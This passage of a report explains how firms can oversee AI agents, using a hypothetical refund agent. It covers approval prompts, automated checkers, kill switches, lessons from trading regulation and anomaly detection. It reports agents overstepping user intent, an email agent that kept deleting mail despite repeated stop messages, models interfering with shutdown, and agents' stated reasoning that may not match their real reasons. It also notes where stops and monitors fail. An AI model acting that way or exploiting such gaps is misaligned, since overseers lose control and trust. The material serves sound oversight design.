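Human review may still be useful despite Green's evidence. A reviewer who stops 40 percent of wrong payments may well earn back her cost under the threshold formula. The danger is that the shop will loosen the agent's permissions or raise its spending cap because she is there. Green would keep human oversight, but he proposes that an agency justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm. He would also let a trustworthy algorithm make most decisions that follow fixed rules and need little discretion. Ordinary refunds fit that description, but a customer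 disputing a refusal probably needs a person with discretion.

A private company has no public to seek approval from, but it can still require evidence by measuring which mistakes its reviewers catch before it relies on them.

### Fewer prompts and better ones

Prompting people less often, to reduce fatigue, did not make them more careful in one version of Yan's experiment. Participants set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

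The content of the prompt seems to matter more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request reveals the problem, because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

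Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
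| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Giving people the relevant facts produced most of the improvement. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the estimated effect ranged from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the reviewers had far more reason to be suspicious than the shop's employee does.

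To apply this, the shop could add two facts to the prompt "Refund 900 dollars to the original card?", namely that this is the customer's third camera claim this year and that the warehouse has received nothing back. But its reviewer would need more time. At the speeds in the experiment, 300 decisions take about 1 hour 20 minutes with the short description and 2 hours 45 minutes with the fullest screen.

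### Time and authority to refuse

A company that wants careful review has to leave time for it. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is presumably time spent making the repair, so extra time alone wouldn't close the gap in results. He et al. recommend setting targets for the amount and thoroughness of human review alongside any target for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, which is better than skipping it whenever the queue gets too long.

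The effect of a reviewer's authority is harder to assess because none of these experiments varied it. Green's judges had full authority to override the algorithm and often used it badly. But a reviewer without authority can't stop anything, and she can lose it through informal pressure. If she has to justify every refusal to an impatient manager, but no approvals, she will learn to approve.

### Planted test errors

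A company can estimate a reviewer's catch rate, which the threshold formula needs, by mixing invented mistakes into her queue and counting how many she catches. Real mistakes are too rare to measure the rate quickly. At 300 reviews a day, about six would reach the shop's reviewer in 20 working days, and the shop wouldn't know about the ones she missed. If it planted three false claims a day, it would have 60 tests in the same period. If she caught 48 of them, her true catch rate would probably be between 68 and 88 percent.

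Tests might also keep reviewers alert, though the evidence is indirect. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects participants fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. Practice may account for some of the increase. Occasional tests could still measure attention but would probably do little to improve it, since the effect of a visible failure seemed to fade after a single correct task.

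The planted claims have to resemble real ones, and approving one must not trigger a payment. Anthropic handled this by changing only the text of the prompt, so the dangerous command never ran. If the employee scores poorly, the shop should first suspect that the queue is too long or that the prompt gives too little information. Punishing the employee would shift blame in the way Green describes.

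### Automated first review

A company can have software check an agent's actions first and send people only the doubtful cases. In Anthropic's checker for Claude Code, a fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower step reasons through whatever the filter flags. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Human reviewers usually see those explanations and often find them persuasive.

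On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless ones. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. It also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to.

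The checker did well compared with ordinary human review, blocking 89 percent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's 1,053 testers faced. Anthropic also analyzed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the checker. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

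A first check would help the shop mainly by making mistakes less rare in the reviewer's queue. Nobody has shown that a checker would have the same error rates on refunds as Anthropic's has on code, but if it did, it would hold for review about 40 correct decisions a day and about 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Roughly one in six of the cases the employee saw would then be a mistake, instead of one in a thousand, and she could spend five minutes on each case and finish in four hours.

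A human reviewer might still approve many of an agent's mistakes when a model screens the actions first. In another version of Yan's experiment, the model sent participants 10 of the 18 actions, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants blocked 53.9 percent of them, slightly less than when they had to approve everything. Human reviewers also catch few of the mistakes that a checker misses. The testers had refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that Anthropic's checker let through.

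## How is a running agent stopped?

Some of the mistakes that reviewers and automatic checkers miss will repeat until somebody stops the agent. Stopping it usually takes several measures, because each one reaches only part of what the agent has started. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Even a simple refund agent has this problem, because other companies' systems continue to process its payments and emails after it halts.

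### The layers of a stop

Pausing the agent is the mildest measure. The software around the model stops taking steps but keeps its place in each task, so a pause suits alerts that may be false. A pause prevents the agent's next decision but may not stop an action already under way.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six frameworks, the ready-made software on which developers build agents. Five of them can ask for approval before an action. In all five, the pause held up only the action that needed approval, and any other action the model had requested in the same step went ahead. The shop's agent might ask to refund 900 dollars for the camera and, in the same step, email the customer that her money is on its way. An employee can still reject the refund, but the email has already been sent. In tests with live models, an action went ahead this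 way in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural episodes from the benchmark τ-bench, the models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw did not show up.

Cancelling ends the task for good, but has a similar gap. Khan found that some tools finished their work after the software had reported the task cancelled or timed out. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the controls built into agent frameworks, explains why. It concludes that stopping work under way is mostly cooperative, meaning that the software sends the task a request to end, and the task may already have done its damage. With A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, an operator can cancel only one task at a time, and the cancellation may fail.

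Blocking an agent's tools works without the agent's cooperation if the block sits in the software between the model and the outside systems. If an employee disables the refund tool, every later call to it fails, but the agent can still look up orders and answer customers. Khan built a gate of this kind that stopped every violation found in the earlier tests and added about a millisecond to each change. This result depends on every action having to pass through the gate. Blocking the tool also doesn't stop refunds that the payment company has already accepted.

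Revoking an agent's credential blocks the agent at the systems that accept that credential. A payment company, for example, will refuse a revoked key no matter which program presents it, so a copy of the agent on a forgotten server can't use it either. If the agent has started other agents, it may have given them their own credentials, which can keep working after the first is revoked. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking a credential should also invalidate every credential derived from it, directly or indirectly. Even then, a copied key works until the revocation reaches the system that accepts it.

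The only stop that *Airlock* describes as forced is ending the agent's processes (its running programs). The employee also has to find and end the processes of any agents that the refund agent started. This doesn't cancel work that the agent has already handed to a queue, a scheduler or another company. For example, a batch of refunds scheduled for midnight stays scheduled if the employee kills the agent at 11 p.m.

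A stop can therefore look complete when it isn't. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's credential and sees its process end. A worker on another machine then picks up the message and completes the reservation. Zhu and Wang propose a barrier at each provider that refuses anything relying on the withdrawn authority. In their tests, an action scheduled earlier still took effect when the operator only cancelled the task or only withdrew authority centrally, but failed with the barrier in place.

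The system reports that the agent is stopped, not stopped or indeterminate, and it never treats a lack of response as stopped. The shop can adopt that rule without new software by recording its payment status as "unknown" until the payment company confirms that nothing is pending.

Operators can cut the machine's network connection when nobody can find the right process or the other measures have failed. This blocks new calls from the machine at once, but it also cuts off its monitoring data and doesn't affect queues, scheduled jobs or copies of the agent elsewhere. The agent may retry its failed calls when someone reconnects the machine, so its credential should stay revoked.

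Rollback comes last because an agent that is still running can overwrite the repairs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes compensating actions in rollback for changes that have already taken effect, such as asking a customer to return a mistaken refund. The rollback functions in agent frameworks mostly restore the agent's own state. *Airlock* notes that they then rerun the later steps, which could repeat a payment.

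In a serious fault, the employee can work through these layers out of order. For the refund agent, she should first revoke the payment credential, since that stops the loss fastest, and then deal with the processes and the scheduler.

### When an abrupt stop does harm

A safe state is one in which the company can leave the system alone without the damage growing. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt in such a state, but *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) objects that provisions like this rarely specify what counts as a safe state. For the refund agent, a workable definition is that every refund is either complete and recorded or not started, no job is waiting to start, and the agent holds no working credential. Customers whose claims are on hold should also know about the delay.

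An abrupt stop can leave a refund half-finished, for example paid but not yet shown in the shop's records. In an orderly stop, the agent accepts no new requests but finishes those it has begun. The better choice depends on how much work is in progress. If each refund takes 30 seconds and the agent handles 10 a minute, about five are in progress at any moment. If all five are wrong, letting them finish costs 250 dollars, which is probably worth it for clean records. At 100 refunds a second, 3,000 are in progress, and letting them finish could cost 150,000 dollars. An abrupt stop is then better, even if employees need 250 hours to check the half-finished refunds at five minutes each.

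Resuming an agent can also do harm. In one framework design that Khan tested, resuming a paused step ran it again from the start, so anything the agent had already done in that step happened twice. The shop can prevent duplicate refunds by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment system reject a second request with the same number.

### How much a slow stop costs

The loss from a repeating fault is roughly

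loss = wrong actions per minute × loss per action × minutes to detect, decide and stop.

Suppose a fault makes every refund wrong, the average refund is 50 dollars, and the shop takes 45 minutes to stop the agent. With a cap of 10 refunds a minute, the agent pays 450 wrong refunds, worth 22,500 dollars. Without a cap, an agent that can issue 100 refunds a second pays 270,000, worth 13.5 million dollars.

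| Refund rate | Loss after 5 seconds | Loss after 5 minutes | Loss after 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a minute | 42 dollars | 2,500 dollars | 22,500 dollars |
| 100 a second | 25,000 dollars | 1.5 million dollars | 13.5 million dollars |

Even at a shop that receives about seven requests a minute, a loop that paid the same claims repeatedly could reach the higher rate, because the number of payments would no longer depend on the number of customers. A fault that only approved bad claims could never reach that rate.

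A rate limit gives people time to act. At 10 refunds a minute, the shop has 45 minutes before it loses 22,500 dollars, compared with four and a half seconds at 100 refunds a second, which isn't long enough to read an alert. The limit slows the loss but doesn't end it or make the refunds more accurate. If nobody intervened, the slower agent would still lose 720,000 dollars in a day. Only a cap on the total ends the loss. The hourly cap of 18,750 dollars proposed earlier for the shop would automatically suspend payments after about 38 minutes at the lower rate and less than four seconds at the higher one.

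Rate limits also delay honest customers. If 20 requests a minute arrived for three hours after Christmas, a limit of 10 a minute would create a queue of 1,800 requests. Once arrivals fell back to seven a minute, the agent would need another ten hours to clear it. The shop could raise the limit for the season, but that would leave less time to react.

The formula also shows which delay to shorten. Suppose the 45 minutes consist of 2 minutes to raise an alert, 40 to find a manager authorized to order the stop, and 3 to withdraw the credential. At 500 dollars a minute, an instant alert would save 1,000 dollars, while letting the employee order the stop herself would save up to 20,000 dollars.

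### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Securities trading is the most mature precedent for stopping software that acts on its own. Its best-known failure was at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, Knight's automatic order router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The account below follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the order's findings.

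In late July a technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one, and nobody checked. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which was still on the eighth server. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that tracked when that function's orders were complete, and hadn't retested the function. When customer orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, the old function kept buying and selling because it could no longer detect that the orders were complete.

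In the formula's terms, Knight made about 89,000 trades a minute, at an average loss of 115 dollars each, for 45 minutes. The average is only a rough guide because the final loss depended on what Knight's unwanted shares were worth.

Knight had chances to notice the fault early. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Its main monitoring tool relied on a person watching the screen, didn't display the limits and fell behind when volumes were high.

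Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, without first stopping the router. This activated the old function on those servers too.

Knight evidently knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had a loss-triggered one for certain strategies, but it had not put one on the router. The company paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

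### What trading rules require

The market access rule, 17 CFR § 240.15c3–5 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), predates Knight's loss and works mainly by prevention. A broker's systems must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a pre-set credit or capital limit. They must also reject duplicate orders and orders whose price or size looks erroneous. The broker must generally keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch, but had Knight complied, its router would have hit a limit that blocked further orders without human intervention.

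The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at any or all trading venues. This is called "kill functionality". The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, since it otherwise can't tell which ones to cancel.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's securities markets authority, allows the kill functionality to be a mixture of switches and procedures rather than one physical button. But one decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, at once.

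Several other articles of the regulation would suit a refund agent with little change:

- Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee switches it on again.
- The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor the trading.
- The firm must be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorder in the market, and must have a plan for the orders and positions left over.

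The five-second rule makes more sense alongside the automatic switch-off. At 100 refunds a second, the shop would lose 25,000 dollars in the five seconds before an alert arrived, more than in the whole 45-minute fault at 10 refunds a minute.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues such as exchanges to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders, for example when the member is technically unable to cancel them or when the order book contains erroneous duplicates. The text reproduced by Better Regulation also requires venues to limit how many orders each member may send per second, and lets them suspend a member's access.

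The *Market Access Rule* page from FINRA, which supervises American brokers, lists failures that continue at some firms despite detailed rules. Some firms set limits that are unreasonable for their business. Some change limits during the day without adequate rules on who must approve the change or on restoring the old limits. A shop that raised its refund cap for the Christmas rush and forgot to lower it in January would be making the same mistake.

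### Where the comparison with trading fails

An AI agent may send an email, change a database and make a payment within a minute, each through a different company, and no common command cancels all three. By contrast, an order to buy shares waits at an exchange in a standard form, and the firm that placed it can cancel it until it executes.

Trading firms also have the exchange as a backup. The nearest equivalent for the refund agent is the payment company, which can refuse suspicious transactions but can't see the agent's emails or database changes. If an agent works across dozens of websites, no single outside party can see and block everything it does.

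The shop's errors are also harder to see. Knight's unwanted shares showed up in an account within minutes, but a wrong refund looks much like a right one, so the shop could take far longer than 45 minutes to detect a problem, even with good software. Knight could also sell the shares it had bought by mistake, though at a loss, while the shop has nothing to sell.

Finally, an AI agent may create helpers or look for another route when a tool fails, whereas a conventional trading algorithm just follows its code. This difference weakens the case for copying the kill functionality unchanged, but strengthens the case for the American approach, with limits that the agent can't change and that reject an action before it leaves the company.

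### The agent that would not stop deleting email

A February 2026 case involved a single user, Summer Yue, whom PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* identifies as director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence. She had connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox.

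Her real inbox was much larger. When a conversation outgrows the text a model can take in at once, the software condenses the earlier part, a step called compaction. The agent lost her instruction in this step, according to a post by Yue reproduced in Willison (2026), and then began deleting emails.

The screenshot she posted shows her trying to stop the agent by message. She asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, it stopped only when she killed all the processes on that machine.

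Both of Yue's controls depended on the agent. The approval rule was a sentence in its instructions, which the software could drop, and the stop order was another message for it to process. The control that worked acted on the processes directly, but she had to be in the room to use it. Withdrawing the agent's access through the email account's settings might have worked from a phone, if she had known in advance where to find them. PC Gamer called the incident a rookie error. That seems harsh, because the test had gone well and the failure appeared only with more data, but the failure supports the advice to rehearse on something close to the real workload.

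In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to stop them, so the agent must not be able to tamper with the switch. The shop's refund agent shouldn't have credentials that let it change its spending cap or the program that shuts it down.

### What agent products offer

Buyers can't assume that an agent comes with a good stop function. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. It found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. It found none for four agents that act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Five of the 30 gave users little chance to step in once a task had begun.

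Staufer and colleagues didn't test the products, so some may have undocumented stop functions, and documented ones may fail in the ways Khan found. The index is also nearly a year old. Still, someone who needs to stop an agent quickly is unlikely to find a function that the developer never documented.

On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. An employee who has to shut down customer service, invoicing and refunds together will want to be very sure before she acts, and at 500 dollars a minute that delay is expensive. Newer products are more selective. Axios describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

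Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI and kept 1,213 of them. The analysis found no stop in roughly 80 percent of these. Where a stop had been possible but was absent, the agent cases mostly lacked the technical means, while the cases of economic and informational harm mostly lacked someone with the legal authority. The 80 percent could be too high, because reports may leave out how an incident ended.

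### Who may order a stop

The refund shop should let any employee on duty stop the agent. A needless half-hour stop delays about 200 refunds, which the shop can pay later, but leaving a faulty agent running for half an hour costs 15,000 dollars at the capped rate.

The shop should also name one person on each shift who has the duty to act, with a deputy for the night, because giving everyone the authority to stop an agent isn't enough. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, but none pressed the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

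After a security incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI told its responders to pause an agent's activity unless they could identify the alert as false within 30 minutes, according to Axios. This rule addresses hesitation by making a pause the default, so the responder no longer has to prove that something is wrong. The shop could use the same rule with a five-minute limit, and waiting that long during a real fault would cost it 2,500 dollars.

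The company must also be able to stop the agent without its supplier. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) advises that a firm using an outside provider's algorithm should be able to suspend it without the provider's consent or help. No such guidance covers a shop that rents its refund agent, but the shop can ask for the same right in the contract. If it can't get that right, it can make sure it controls the payment credential itself.

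Someone outside the shop may stop its agent without asking. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access in stages until 1 July. A business whose agent ran on either model needed another model or enough staff to do the work by hand.

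Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping a system in only seven. None fully covers how the people involved should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may run again.

### Drills and restarts

Drills for stopping agents could be modelled on trading rules. Under Regulation 2017/589, trading firms must test their continuity arrangements every year and check that their controls can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. They must also test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours. ESMA's briefing suggests retesting after any change to the kill switch's logic.

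The shop could run a drill in which a test copy of the refund agent starts approving every claim. A colleague who doesn't know when the drill will happen has to notice the problem, decide to stop the agent and stop it, while someone else times each step. The team then counts the test payments that went through after the stop and checks the scheduler for leftover jobs. This drill doesn't test whether the real credential can be revoked, so the shop should try that separately, at a quiet hour.

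Drills carry risks of their own. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the test data, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its checklist and limited that system, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

Restarting an agent requires more caution than stopping it, so the person under the most pressure to clear the queue shouldn't make the decision. When a trading system has switched itself off, the European Commission leaves the decision to a designated employee. At the shop, the designated employee should first see an explanation of the fault, a list of half-finished refunds with the outcome of each, and confirmation that no old jobs or credentials remain. The agent can then restart with a new credential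 and a limit of one refund a minute. If the fault is still there, ten minutes at that rate will cost 500 dollars.

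## How is abnormal behaviour detected?

A stop procedure only helps once somebody notices that something is wrong. Companies can check an agent's actions against fixed rules, compare its behaviour with its own past behaviour, or have a second AI model review its work. These methods can reveal a sudden surge of bad payments from the online shop's refund agent within minutes. A single wrong refund that looks like any other is much harder to find, and because such refunds are rare, most alerts about them will be false.

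### Fixed rules and limits

A rule tests an action against a condition that someone wrote in advance. When the refund agent calls the refund tool, the software between the model and the payment system reads the order number, the amount and the card. It looks up relevant records, such as earlier refunds on the same order, and tests each condition. If a condition fails, the software either blocks the call or lets it through and raises an alert.

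The shop might start with four rules:

- Block any refund that would bring the total for an order above its price.
- Raise an alert if the courier hasn't recorded a delivery.
- Raise an alert after the fifth refund to one card within an hour.
- Raise an alert if the agent looks up the same order more than 20 times, since it may be stuck in a loop.

The first rule can block payments because no correct refund breaks it. The second should only raise an alert, because a correct refund can break it, such as one for a parcel that never arrived.

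Rules take so little compute that they can run on every action, and the employee who receives an alert can see which condition failed. But they miss problems their author didn't foresee. If the agent misreads a delivery date and refunds 50 dollars for a lamp the customer returned too late, a rule finds the mistake only if it compares the dates itself.

Rules also pile up, because people add one after each incident and are reluctant to remove any. Suppose 20 rules each independently flag 1 correct refund in 1,000. Together they flag 1 − 0.999<sup>20</sup>, or about 2 percent, which means 200 false alerts a day. The shop should record how many real errors each rule finds and tighten the ones that produce only false alerts, but it can keep rules that never fire, since they add almost no work.

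### Comparison with normal behaviour

Statistical detection doesn't need a list of forbidden actions. The shop chooses a measure, such as the share of claims the agent approves, and records it for several weeks. This gives an average and a standard deviation, which describes how far the measure usually strays from the average. For each new period, the software calculates

*z* = (observed value − average) / standard deviation

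and raises an alert if *z* is above 3 or below −3, a common limit.

Suppose a fault makes the agent approve every claim. About 70 claims arrive in ten minutes, and the agent normally approves 80 percent of them, or 56. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is √(70 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 3.3. Approving all 70 gives a *z* of about 4.2, so the first full ten-minute period triggers an alert. By then the shop has paid 14 claims it should have refused, worth 700 dollars. The hourly cap on total refunds would also have stopped the agent, but only after about 3,750 dollars of wrong payments.

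The same method is nearly useless against a small increase in errors. If the agent starts paying 10 more wrong refunds a day, the daily total rises by 10, while its standard deviation is 40, so *z* is 0.25. Adding up the refunds over several days helps slowly, because the excess grows with the number of days and the standard deviation grows with the square root of that number. The total would take 144 days to reach a *z* of 3, by which time the shop would have lost 72,000 dollars.

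Measuring each product separately could reveal an error that affects only one of them, but every measure adds false alerts. If a measure follows the normal distribution, it will be more than three standard deviations from its mean by chance about 0.27 percent of the time. With 144 ten-minute periods a day, one measure would produce about 0.4 false alerts a day, and a hundred measures would produce about 39.

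### When normal behaviour drifts

An agent's normal behaviour changes for good reasons, for example when returns rise after Christmas, a new courier breaks more lamps, or the supplier replaces the model. The shop can account for these changes by recalculating the average every day from the previous four weeks, but the software then also comes to treat a fault that develops slowly as normal.

Suppose the agent becomes more lenient, and the share of claims it approves rises by half a percentage point a week. The daily share has a standard deviation of 2 points because the mix of claims varies. On any day, the share is only about 1 point above the average of the previous four weeks, so an alert is unlikely. After 20 weeks, the agent approves 90 percent of claims instead of 80 and pays out an extra 50,000 dollars a day. A comparison with a fixed average from before the change would have triggered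 an alert after about 12 weeks.

A fixed average causes false alerts when the business itself has changed, so the shop should use both a fixed and a moving average. The moving average is better at finding sudden faults, and the fixed one is better at finding slow ones. An employee should replace the fixed average only after finding out why behaviour changed, which will usually mean reading some of the claims.

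Neither average helps if the agent was already making the mistake when the shop started measuring. A replacement model also needs a new baseline. Until it has one, the shop can treat it like a new agent and give it lower limits.

### A second model that reads the agent's work

Some mistakes are hard to express as a rule or a number, such as a photograph that shows a different lamp from the one in the order. A second AI model can look for these. The software gives it the customer's claim, the returns policy, and the agent's tool calls with their results, and asks whether the evidence supports the refund. The model returns a score and a short explanation, and the software raises an alert if the score passes a set limit. Running this check before the payment makes every customer wait a little longer, but if it runs afterwards, the shop can only try to recover the money and prevent a repeat.

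The second model can miss a problem if it reads only one step at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that when a model works alone for hours or days, each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence as it develops. The refund agent could make a simpler mistake of this kind by wrongly recording a lamp as returned, then paying a later claim because of that record. The payment would look correct on its own, but a monitor that also sees the earlier step and can check the warehouse's scans might find the error.

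The monitor can also read the reasoning that the agent writes as it works. This might reveal, before any payment is made, that the agent has confused two customers. The shop should treat alarming reasoning as grounds for an alert. But the agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the shop should never cancel an alert because the reasoning sounds good.

A model that checks an agent's work may miss the same errors as the agent, especially if both are the same model. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, agents were poor at judging code written by the same model. A different model is a better choice for the checker, but giving the checker evidence the agent didn't use, such as the courier's own record, probably helps more than changing the model.

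### Wrong refunds that look normal

The three detectors have different weaknesses, which is the best reason to combine them:

| Event at the shop | Fixed rules | Statistical comparison | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty refunds go to one card in an hour | Found at once | Found only if the shop measures refunds per card | Found if it sees the refunds together |
| The agent approves every claim | Found only by a cap on the total | Found in about ten minutes | Found case by case, if at all |
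| The agent misreads one delivery date | Found if a rule compares the dates | Missed | Found if it sees the courier's record |
| The agent becomes lenient over several months | Missed | Found only against a fixed average | Probably missed |
| A customer sends a convincing photograph of someone else's broken lamp | Missed | Missed | Probably missed |

In the last case, the agent pays the right amount to the right card for an apparently good reason. Every record available to the detectors supports the payment, so reading those records more carefully won't help. The shop needs other evidence, such as a warehouse inspection of the returned lamp.

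Customers' reactions are another source of evidence. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to analyse users' responses and find failures nobody had anticipated. The shop could have a model read customers' replies to the agent's emails. This would mainly uncover wrongly refused refunds, which the approval threshold doesn't cover.

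### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the refund agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one for each request, and 10 are wrong. A detector catches 90 percent of the wrong ones and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the correct ones. It flags 9 wrong actions and about 100 of the 9,990 correct ones, so the shop gets about 109 alerts a day, of which only 9 are for wrong actions.

A detector can therefore be right about 99 percent of correct actions and still be wrong in 11 alerts out of 12. This is the base-rate problem. If *p* is the share of actions that are wrong, *d* the detector's catch rate and *f* its false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

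*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

When errors are rare, the false alarm rate has far more effect on this share than the catch rate does:

| Catch rate | False alarm rate | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 509 | 9 | 2% |
| 90% | 1% | 109 | 9 | 8% |
| 100% | 1% | 110 | 10 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 19 | 9 | 47% |

A buyer who knows only that a product catches 90 percent of errors can't tell which row applies. The shop can find out by running the detector on past refunds that employees have carefully checked, mixed with some invented wrong ones. If the detector catches 90 of 100 invented errors, its true catch rate on errors of that kind is probably between 83 and 94 percent, but real errors may be harder to spot.

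Alerts that are mostly false can still be worth reading. Under the escalation formula, review without a detector was worthwhile only for refunds above 2,500 dollars. About 1 in 12 flagged refunds is wrong, which lowers the threshold for those refunds to about 30 dollars. The average refund of 50 dollars is therefore worth reviewing if the detector has flagged it and the employee sees it before the money leaves.

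The problem is much worse for rarer events. If one action in a million were a serious breach, the same detector would raise about 11,000 false alarms for every real one.

### How a second check reduces the work

If each alert takes five minutes, 109 alerts take just over nine hours, longer than one employee's shift. A slower, more thorough check could examine the alerts first. If it confirms 90 percent of the real ones and dismisses 90 percent of the false ones, about 8 real and 10 false alerts reach the employee, who can finish in an hour and a half.

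The second check also misses about one real error a day, which costs 50 dollars on average. But the employee does 91 fewer reviews, which saves 182 dollars at 2 dollars each, so the check is worthwhile for ordinary refunds.

Checking in stages also reduces computing costs. If the quick check costs a tenth of a cent and the thorough one 20 cents, running the thorough check on every action would cost 2,000 dollars a day. Running the quick one on every action and the thorough one only on the 109 alerts would cost about 32 dollars.

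These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two models reading the same evidence will often get the same cases wrong. If the second check dismissed only half of the false alerts, 58 would remain, and the employee would need nearly five hours.

### Severity levels

Severity levels don't reduce the number of alerts, but they determine which ones interrupt somebody. The size of the refund is an obvious measure of severity and a poor one, since the shop's worst faults consist of many small payments. A better measure is how much the shop could lose if nobody looked for an hour. On that basis, the shop could use three levels:

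- A single doubtful refund is low severity. The software holds the payment, and an employee looks at it the same day.
- A pattern involving one customer or card is medium severity. The software holds all refunds to that card, and an employee looks within the hour.
- A sign that the agent itself is faulty is high severity. The software pauses the agent and phones the person on duty.

Every level needs a named recipient, or the alerts may go unread, like Knight Capital's 97 emails.

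### When an automatic pause is worth its cost

Holding only the flagged refund is far less disruptive than pausing the whole agent on every alert. It delays about 100 honest customers a day and doesn't affect the other 9,900 requests. With 109 alerts a day and five minutes to check each one, pausing the agent every time would stop all its work for nine hours a day.

A pause of the whole agent needs stronger evidence. Let *q* be the chance that the alert is real, *S* the loss that a pause prevents and *F* the cost of a false pause. Pausing is worthwhile when

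*q* × *S* > (1 − *q*) × *F*.

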